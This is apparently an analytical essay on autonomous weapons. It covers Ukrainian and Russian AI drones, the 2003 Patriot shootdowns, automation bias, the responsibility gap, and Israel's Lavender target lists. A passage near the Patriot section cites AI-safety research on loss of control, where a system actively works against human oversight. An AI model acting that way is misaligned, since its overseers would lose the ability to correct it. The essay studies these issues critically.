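| Radio link, guidance that can also choose | A person, or the machine in 20 flights of 100 | 66% |
| No link at all | The machine | 60% |
| Cable, no onboard guidance | A person | 72.5% |

On these numbers, most of the improvement comes from guidance that leaves the choice of target with a person. Letting the machine make that choice too adds another 11 percentage points. A drone with no pilot does worse than one flown by a pilot for as long as the link lasts, because the pilot hits more often than the software. If the software became better than the pilot, the military case for keeping the link would disappear, leaving only the legal and moral case.

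The cable in the last row gives an army under heavy jamming an alternative to letting drones choose their own targets. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that these drones had grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. But the cable limits the drone's range and keeps the pilot within reach of the units that hunt pilots.

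### The reported combat figures

CSIS reports a larger improvement than the invented example gives. It says autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and that a unit that once needed eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. These figures are consistent, since the average number of drones needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate, or about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

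To reproduce these figures in the example, the link would have to survive only about 15% of the time, and onboard guidance would have to hit about 74% of the time, almost as often as a pilot with a perfect connection. That may overstate how well the software performs. CSIS attributes the low starting rate partly to unskilled operators, so jamming does not explain the whole difference. The numbers also come from interviews with officers who want the technology and companies that sell it, rather than from a trial of both kinds of drone against the same defences. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on an exact point. That standard may be good enough for hitting a truck in a field but not one in a village street.

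These figures concern drones that find their own way to a target. They are little evidence about drones that choose their own targets, because CSIS found that people were still making the decisions to attack. The technology was also rare at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In September 2026, eighteen months after the CSIS study, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still found that AI could help a drone navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator.

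Onboard guidance does nothing against other defences. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* reports that Russian vehicles and positions now have netting, spaced bar armour and padding as well as short-range jammers. A net stops a drone whether a person or a computer is steering it. Air defences also shoot down many of the larger drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI finding that about one in ten long-range strike drones get through.

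### Decoys and retraining

Jamming does not affect a drone that uses its own recognition software instead of the link, but the enemy can deceive that software by camouflaging real targets or setting out decoys.

Suppose that in a test a drone's software recognises 90% of armoured vehicles. The enemy then parks 10 real vehicles among 30 decoys, and the software also accepts half of the decoys. It marks 9 real vehicles and 15 decoys as targets, so only 37.5% of its attacks go towards real vehicles. The software still recognises 90% of armoured vehicles, but the test contained no decoys, so it could not measure how often the software would mistake them for real vehicles. If the developers retrain the software until it accepts only a tenth of the decoys, it marks 9 real vehicles and 3 decoys, and 75% of its attacks go towards real vehicles until the enemy builds better decoys.

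Ukrainian developers have organised their work around this cycle. CSIS found that they train small models on small datasets because they can retrain those models quickly and run them on cheap chips. The software can recognise some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, which is a fair reply to critics who assume that people are harder to deceive. CSIS also concludes that recognition software needs a constant supply of new combat data to stay accurate.

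Fast retraining answers the military side of the objection well, but it makes the legal side harder. The draft treaty elements that governments discussed in Geneva in 2026 would require testing in realistic and varied conditions, a requirement that the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends. A weapon that passed such a test in March and received new software in April is a different weapon in the respect that matters most. An army can keep the tested version as it goes out of date, or field an update that nobody has tested as thoroughly. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware, keep them for years, and never planned for a weapon whose abilities might expand considerably within a week. Automatic tests on every update could narrow the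 gap if somebody keeps adding the enemy's latest tricks to them.

Deception can also put civilians at risk. If soldiers hide their vehicles under farm sheeting, the attacker's developers will be tempted to make the software accept shapes that look less like vehicles. The software would then find more hidden vehicles, but it would also mistake more tractors for military vehicles. A pilot ordered to find hidden vehicles faces the same problem but can look for a second clue before attacking.

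### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 24 August 2026 The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had entirely guided the Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

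The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six. Investigators believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it chose its own final target. This one did not reach the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel. One of the three victims, the student Tetiana Bubynets, died in hospital.

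Investigators gave several reasons for thinking that nobody was flying the drones. The aircraft had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting a radio signal. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the software, so Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. They could also read code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

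This evidence varies in strength. A missing antenna and a silent radio show that no pilot was steering by radio, but the same would be true of a drone flying blindly to a preset point on a map, as older cruise missiles do. The camera and the computer might have been used only for navigation. Only the code shows that the drone could select a target, and the public knows about the code only from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that the pictures showed its product. The newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

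The evidence of autonomy is still fairly good because it does not depend on a single wreck. Ukraine had found a similar aircraft, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before 6 July, and it says that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Investigators could also learn more from this wreckage than they usually can from autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon with no data link may leave neither an operator's log nor a video recording, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful. Encryption would also have hidden this drone's code. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt their own drone software to stop the enemy from copying it.

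A pilot watching the video might have prevented the deaths by steering round the building, or by turning away on seeing people run for shelter. But five days before the strike, Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* that Russian forces were already attacking petrol stations in the region. The drones were continuing a campaign that people had chosen, and a pilot who had accepted that campaign might not have turned away.

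### Did a person choose the target?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the July drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had chosen gas cylinders as the target, decided to launch the drone and chosen which petrol station to send it towards. He says this left "not an enormous amount of choice" to the drone. His doubt deserves attention because a fully autonomous attack would help his argument for a ban.

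Sparrow also notes that armies have long had similar weapons. Besides the radar-hunting Harpy, he mentions an American anti-ship missile that picks out the most valuable ship in a group, or the next most valuable if an earlier missile has already destroyed the first. A modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. The Zaporizhzhia case seemed new to him because Russia had used such a weapon, it ran on a chip that many others could buy, and it had killed civilians.

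The disagreement is mostly about the word "select". By the Pentagon's definition, the July drone counts as an autonomous weapon if the investigators are right, because nobody had picked the particular tank to attack. The Harpy counts for the same reason. Sparrow calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it makes a substantive choice. His definition makes it easier to see who is responsible, since the people who aimed a weapon at a petrol station cannot blame the software for attacking one. The Pentagon's definition better reflects what jamming has changed. A pilot who locks a drone onto one tank and then loses the link has still chosen that tank, whereas the programmer of the July drone had chosen only a kind of object and a place to look for it.

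According to The Insider, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions cover only Russia, so they don't rule out an earlier Ukrainian case.

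### The test near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) had made that earlier case public on 10 June 2026. In Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test, the ten quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which nobody could see any video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Ukrainian pilots later sent other drones to check the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

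Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. He develops drones and might gain from a reputation for advanced ones, although he was also admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid. Small Wars Journal notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. CSIS, after dozens of interviews, wrote in March 2025 that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Its researchers could have missed a single secret test, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict, but no independent evidence supports Kokhanovskyy's.

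If the test happened as he described it, it also shows why such drones are hard to assess. With no video, the only evidence of what they attacked was what lay on the ground when the piloted drones arrived. The pilots could count bodies, but they could not tell whether one of the soldiers had already been wounded or had put his hands up, or how many of the ten drones had missed. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that armed forces do better with humans in the loop. Ukraine has not repeated the test, which is some evidence for that view, but the legal ban would explain this equally well.

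Ukraine has since moved closer to autonomy without openly abandoning the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. A June 2026 article in Small Wars Journal says Kokhanovskyy was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

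### Objects and people

On 25 August 2026, the day after the report on Zaporizhzhia, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 appeal for a treaty. In the text published by the ICRC, they warn that the world has come close to a "moral red line", which they describe as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle, and UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* refers to "unconfirmed reports".

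The appeal's wording covers targeting humans, not killing them. In Zaporizhzhia the drone was searching for propane tanks and killed three people near its path. According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones near Chasiv Yar attacked soldiers because they were there. If his account is true, Ukraine crossed the appeal's line on targeting humans two years before the appeal was made, while the Russian strike, which killed civilians, did not cross it. A rule about targeting people is therefore not enough to protect them.

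That month the Red Cross wanted two additions to the draft treaty elements, which together cover both cases. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target description represents people. This would forbid the Chasiv Yar test. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces and criminals may acquire them once they exist.

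The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, which are military regardless of who uses them or where they are. Many other objects are lawful targets only for a time. A civilian bus is one only while it carries troops, and a weapon that recognises buses by their shape cannot distinguish a bus carrying troops from one carrying civilians. The same is true of a propane tank, which might supply an army or people's homes. This rule would have excluded the July drone even if it had flown perfectly. Governments had already removed the restriction from the draft, and the Red Cross was asking them to put it back.

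Both rules would fit the problem of jamming reasonably well where the targets are vehicles. A drone that loses its link on the way to a column of tanks could still finish the attack, and a commander could reduce the danger to anyone nearby by setting limits on area and time before launch. Some danger would remain, because an enemy can park a tank beside a house or put a decoy there. The rules would hamper an army most in attacks on infantry. Jammers protect soldiers on foot as well as tanks, and an army short of people, like Ukraine's, has strong reasons to want drones that can hunt enemy infantry without a pilot.

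Surrender is the hardest part of that case. A Russian prisoner quoted in the CSIS study said that he had seen only drones on the battlefield and had met Ukrainian soldiers only when he gave himself up. A drone with no link to a pilot would have to recognise a surrender by itself, even when the soldier is half hidden by smoke or too badly hurt to lift his arms. Developers could train it to do so, but soldiers might then pretend to surrender to stop it. The developers would have to decide how often the drone should treat an apparent surrender as real.

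## Losing control under supervision: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A drone with no radio link can't be called off, but other automated weapons keep a person on the loop, and armed forces rely on that person to stop a mistaken attack. The loss-of-control objection is that this safeguard often fails, because the supervisor may not understand what the machine is doing or may have no time to act. Two incidents from the invasion of Iraq show how this can happen. In March and April 2003, US Army units operating the Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators.

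A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a crew watches the tracks of approaching objects. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot covers lower airspace, where many friendly aircraft fly.

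John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, and his laboratory studied the human causes of the shootdowns for the Army. He had also warned against the automatic mode in 1992, so he was not a neutral observer.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the aircraft began its descent. Its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply.

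The crew had about one minute to decide. The battery fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, given the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other traffic in the area. The board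 calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a working IFF reply would have saved this aircraft, but the next one with a fault would have faced the same broad criteria and a crew with the same training.

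### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second check before each shot. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher would not fire until somebody returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles killed him near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's explanation. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also identified a missile and concluded it was under attack. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

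Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then found White's aircraft where the ballistic missile should have been.

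In Central Command's account, people decided to fire based on bad evidence, while in Hawley's, nobody made that decision and the step that commanders had added as a safeguard set off the launch. Hawley explains how a radar could show a ballistic missile where there was only a much slower aircraft, which the official summary did not, but he was writing fourteen years later. In both accounts, several people were supervising the system and none stopped the attack.

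### From boredom to automation bias

Supervision starts to fail long before an alarm, because people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked for Hawley's help, described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Automation leaves operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch.

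Operators who rarely control a system by hand also understand it less well. To overrule the software, they must know how it classifies objects and when it tends to be wrong, so automation can require more expertise. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles, the Army became confident in the automatic mode and reduced the training and experience of its crews. Much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills, in which a crew could learn to carry out an engagement correctly without learning to recognise one that should not happen.

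When the alarm sounds, the operators must quickly work out what else is in the air, whether a friendly aircraft is due and whether a missing IFF reply means anything. Every check takes time, and if the missile is real, the delay may kill them. Automation bias is strongest here because accepting the software's answer is quickest, and long experience of correct answers makes it seem safe. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

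The same bias can affect people who use software only for advice. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to find the safest routes for convoys. An attack killed soldiers on a road the program had recommended. Convoys had stopped using that road because it was so dangerous, and the program treated the absence of recent attacks as a sign of safety. Operators could have caught the error only if they had known why the data showed no recent attacks.

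Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a naval combat system separate from Patriot. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The paper calls this algorithm aversion. A crew whose only lesson from the Tornado shootdown was to distrust its software might make the same mistake.

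### Why half the alarms can be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a radar tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile missile. Its software detects 99% of hostile missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of friendly aircraft.

- The expected number of true alarms is 1 × 0.99 = 0.99.
- The expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.
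- The share of alarms that are false is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 50%.

The software correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft, but only about half of its alarms are real. A crew told only that the system is "99.9% accurate" could easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

The proportion changes with the number of attackers. If 100 hostile missiles arrived among the same 1,000 friendly aircraft, there would be 99 true alarms and one false one, and the crew would be right to trust the software. Automatic mode makes most sense against this kind of attack. But in the Iraq war, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At 4,000 to one, the invented error rates would make about 80% of alarms false.

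The real system did better than that. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles. Two of them, or 18%, were the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. He includes the Tornado, although the software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. His count leaves out any false alarms that crews dismissed. Two errors in 41,000 flights is also a low rate, but about 60 batteries were watching the sky, and the board estimates that they had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two errors.

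As with the three reports that misled Ramos in Khowst, a second battery is a good check only if its errors are independent of the first's. Independent errors would cut the expected number of friendly aircraft flagged by both batteries from 1 to 0.001. But if the same interference or software flaw caused errors in both, half of the double alarms would still be false. The two batteries near Karbala were probably less independent than their operators realised. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) studies a similar problem between a person and an AI. In its model, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate because people may treat overlapping evidence as independent.

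### Three ways to lose control

"Losing control" of a weapon can mean at least three things:

- **The machine errs.** It classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, or reports a missile that does not exist.
- **The supervisor cannot intervene in time.** A person has the authority to stop the attack but lacks the minutes, information or skill to use it.
- **Nobody can fairly take the blame.** The attack was wrong, but no individual knew enough or had enough power over it to deserve punishment.

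These problems need different remedies. Narrower criteria might have stopped the software from misclassifying the Tornado, but they would not give a crew more time in the next emergency. More time would not have helped the tactical director in Hawley's account, who misunderstood what the order would do. A clear rule about who is responsible might satisfy a bereaved family without preventing another death.

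AI safety researchers use "loss of control" more broadly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In the "active" form, the system works against human oversight, which Patriot did not do. In the "passive" form, people hand over more and more decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. The Army's growing reliance on automatic mode after 1991 was a small example of this.

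### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow developed the best-known argument about blame in 2007. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could behave unpredictably, and the commander did not choose the particular target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that if the weapon's choices are really its own, it is unfair to blame any of the people, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

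Pfaff, a research professor at the US Army War College, adds a practical warning that rules lose their force when nobody answers for breaking them, and that soldiers who can blame a machine have an incentive to use it more often. But he does not think this makes the weapons evil in themselves. He would divide responsibility among the people who design, buy, command and operate them. Operators must understand how the machine interprets its instructions and be able to prevent violations. Where operators cannot intervene, commanders should use the machine only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

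This reply works well for a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it often makes mistakes. He is responsible for taking the risk even if he did not choose the victim, just as someone who fires into a crowd is responsible for whoever is hit. The reply works less well in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be liable for crimes he knew or should have known about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before it causes harm. It also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof to make states, instead of individuals, answer for such harm. This would give victims somebody to claim against but would not identify a culprit.

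The Patriot cases are weak evidence for Sparrow's gap, because the software followed criteria that people had written and the Army had chosen the training. Hawley had described the dangers in a paper eleven years earlier, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. People were responsible, but so many shared the responsibility that nobody was held to account. Central Command decided that the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

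Investigators may also blame the wrong person. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

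Blame was easier to justify in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who had just come on shift did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. But the investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. It judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and the Navy took action against the operators involved. A supervisor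 who had the time and information to stop an attack can fairly take some blame for it, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less of both.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this was impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and that it effectively removed Patriot from the war. The restriction did no harm because the Iraqis happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. In 2017 the Air Force still controlled Patriot engagements.

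The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air defence systems, and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed poorly in exercises. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British began work on a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with a ground or air controller after each take-off.

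The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added oversight of decisions to fire. It also taught trainees to question the software's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But in 2017 Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved people out of the job before they became proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

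### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

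On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also responded more to information about how well a system had been tested. But they rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

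The results suggest that military education can reduce automation bias, though the cadets differed from the public in other ways too. The experiment did not reproduce the conditions in a Patriot control station. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short to produce the boredom of a long watch, and the advice was wrong so often that participants had little reason to become complacent. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate. The experiment also could not test whether people notice a danger that the machine has missed.

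### A case against autonomy, or against bad training?

Much of the evidence points to bad training and design. Narrower criteria, a working IFF reply or a better connection to headquarters might each have saved the Tornado. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against mass missile attacks, where people would be too slow.

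People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no Patriot battery is involved. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. According to Phillips (2026), *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting". These incidents do not show whether people or machines make such errors more often, but they are a reason not to assume that more human control would have eliminated the errors.

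But Hawley does not think training can solve the whole problem. He doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for supervising a nearly autonomous system would be, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex one. Better software may even make the supervisor less useful. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes a year and an alert crew catches five of them. An improved system makes only two, but the crew has come to trust it and catches neither. Wrongful attacks still fall from five to two. An army could reasonably choose the improved system, provided it justified the choice by the machine's own error rate and did not count the crew as a safeguard.

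The Patriot cases are stronger evidence against relying on a last-minute human veto than against automation itself. They also show how hard it is to choose safe limits for automation in advance. If an army had responded to the Tornado shootdown by allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, which move very differently from aircraft, the limit would not have protected White. According to Hawley, the batteries that killed him were already in ballistic-missile mode, and their screens showed a missile that did not exist.

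## Killing at volume: machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. Unlike a Patriot battery in automatic mode, they cannot fire by themselves, and a person formally approves each attack they help to prepare. Critics cite them because they think this approval can become meaningless when software proposes targets faster than people can examine them. If so, a treaty that only required a person to approve each attack would change very little.

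### How Lavender marked people

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

By their account, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched for similar features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that a system like Lavender might use,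 including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a senior Hamas member at home had to cross-check the evidence of the target's seniority, find his address and establish when he was there. This was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

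The only remaining identity check for junior suspects was an officer confirming that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The check could not catch what B. described as the most common mistake, which was targeting a son, brother or stranger to whom a militant had given his phone. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family.

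### What the reported figures add up to

Two simple calculations show the scale:

- **Review time:** 37,000 × 20 seconds is 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. A single officer working eight hours a day could have reviewed the whole list in 26 days.
- **Errors:** 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people who did not belong to the groups' military wings.

The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so the second figure is not a death toll. It is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, then allowing for chance alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

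The error rate would also change with the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. Suppose a list of 20,000 names is 10% wrong, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 weaker matches, of which 30% are wrong. The longer list contains 5,000 errors among 30,000 names, or about 17%. Neither a sample taken at the old threshold nor a check of each target's sex would reveal the increase.

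A proper review would have taken much longer, but it was possible. At two hours per case, the full list would have taken 74,000 hours, or 37 days for 200 analysts working ten hours a day. One of Abraham's sources argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior suspect, so an army must accept the machine's margin of error. But the army itself had chosen to pursue so many junior suspects so quickly.

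The army's choice to attack its targets at home probably endangered civilians more than mistaken identity did. Another officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army struck 100 such houses using a list that was 90% accurate, it would kill 90 members, 10 wrongly marked men and 1,000 other people. A perfectly accurate list would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 110 of the 1,010 people who were not members, but the other 900 would still die. The officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

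### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it used no AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that analysts must examine each case independently, that an authorised officer must approve the target, and that a commander then decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

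Much of this describes what the regulations require, while the six officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army ignored its own rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two and notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The accounts contradict each other on prediction, however, and the army's own officers have made its denial harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the commander of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, the kind of prediction that the army later said it did not use. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had used the system in 2021. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

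Abraham opposes the war and looks for evidence of war crimes, so he is not a neutral reporter. In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview, he says he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rests only on testimony. Some of his sources were appalled by what they had seen, while others saw nothing wrong with it and were happy to talk. The second group had less reason to make the army look bad. Abraham adds that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians.

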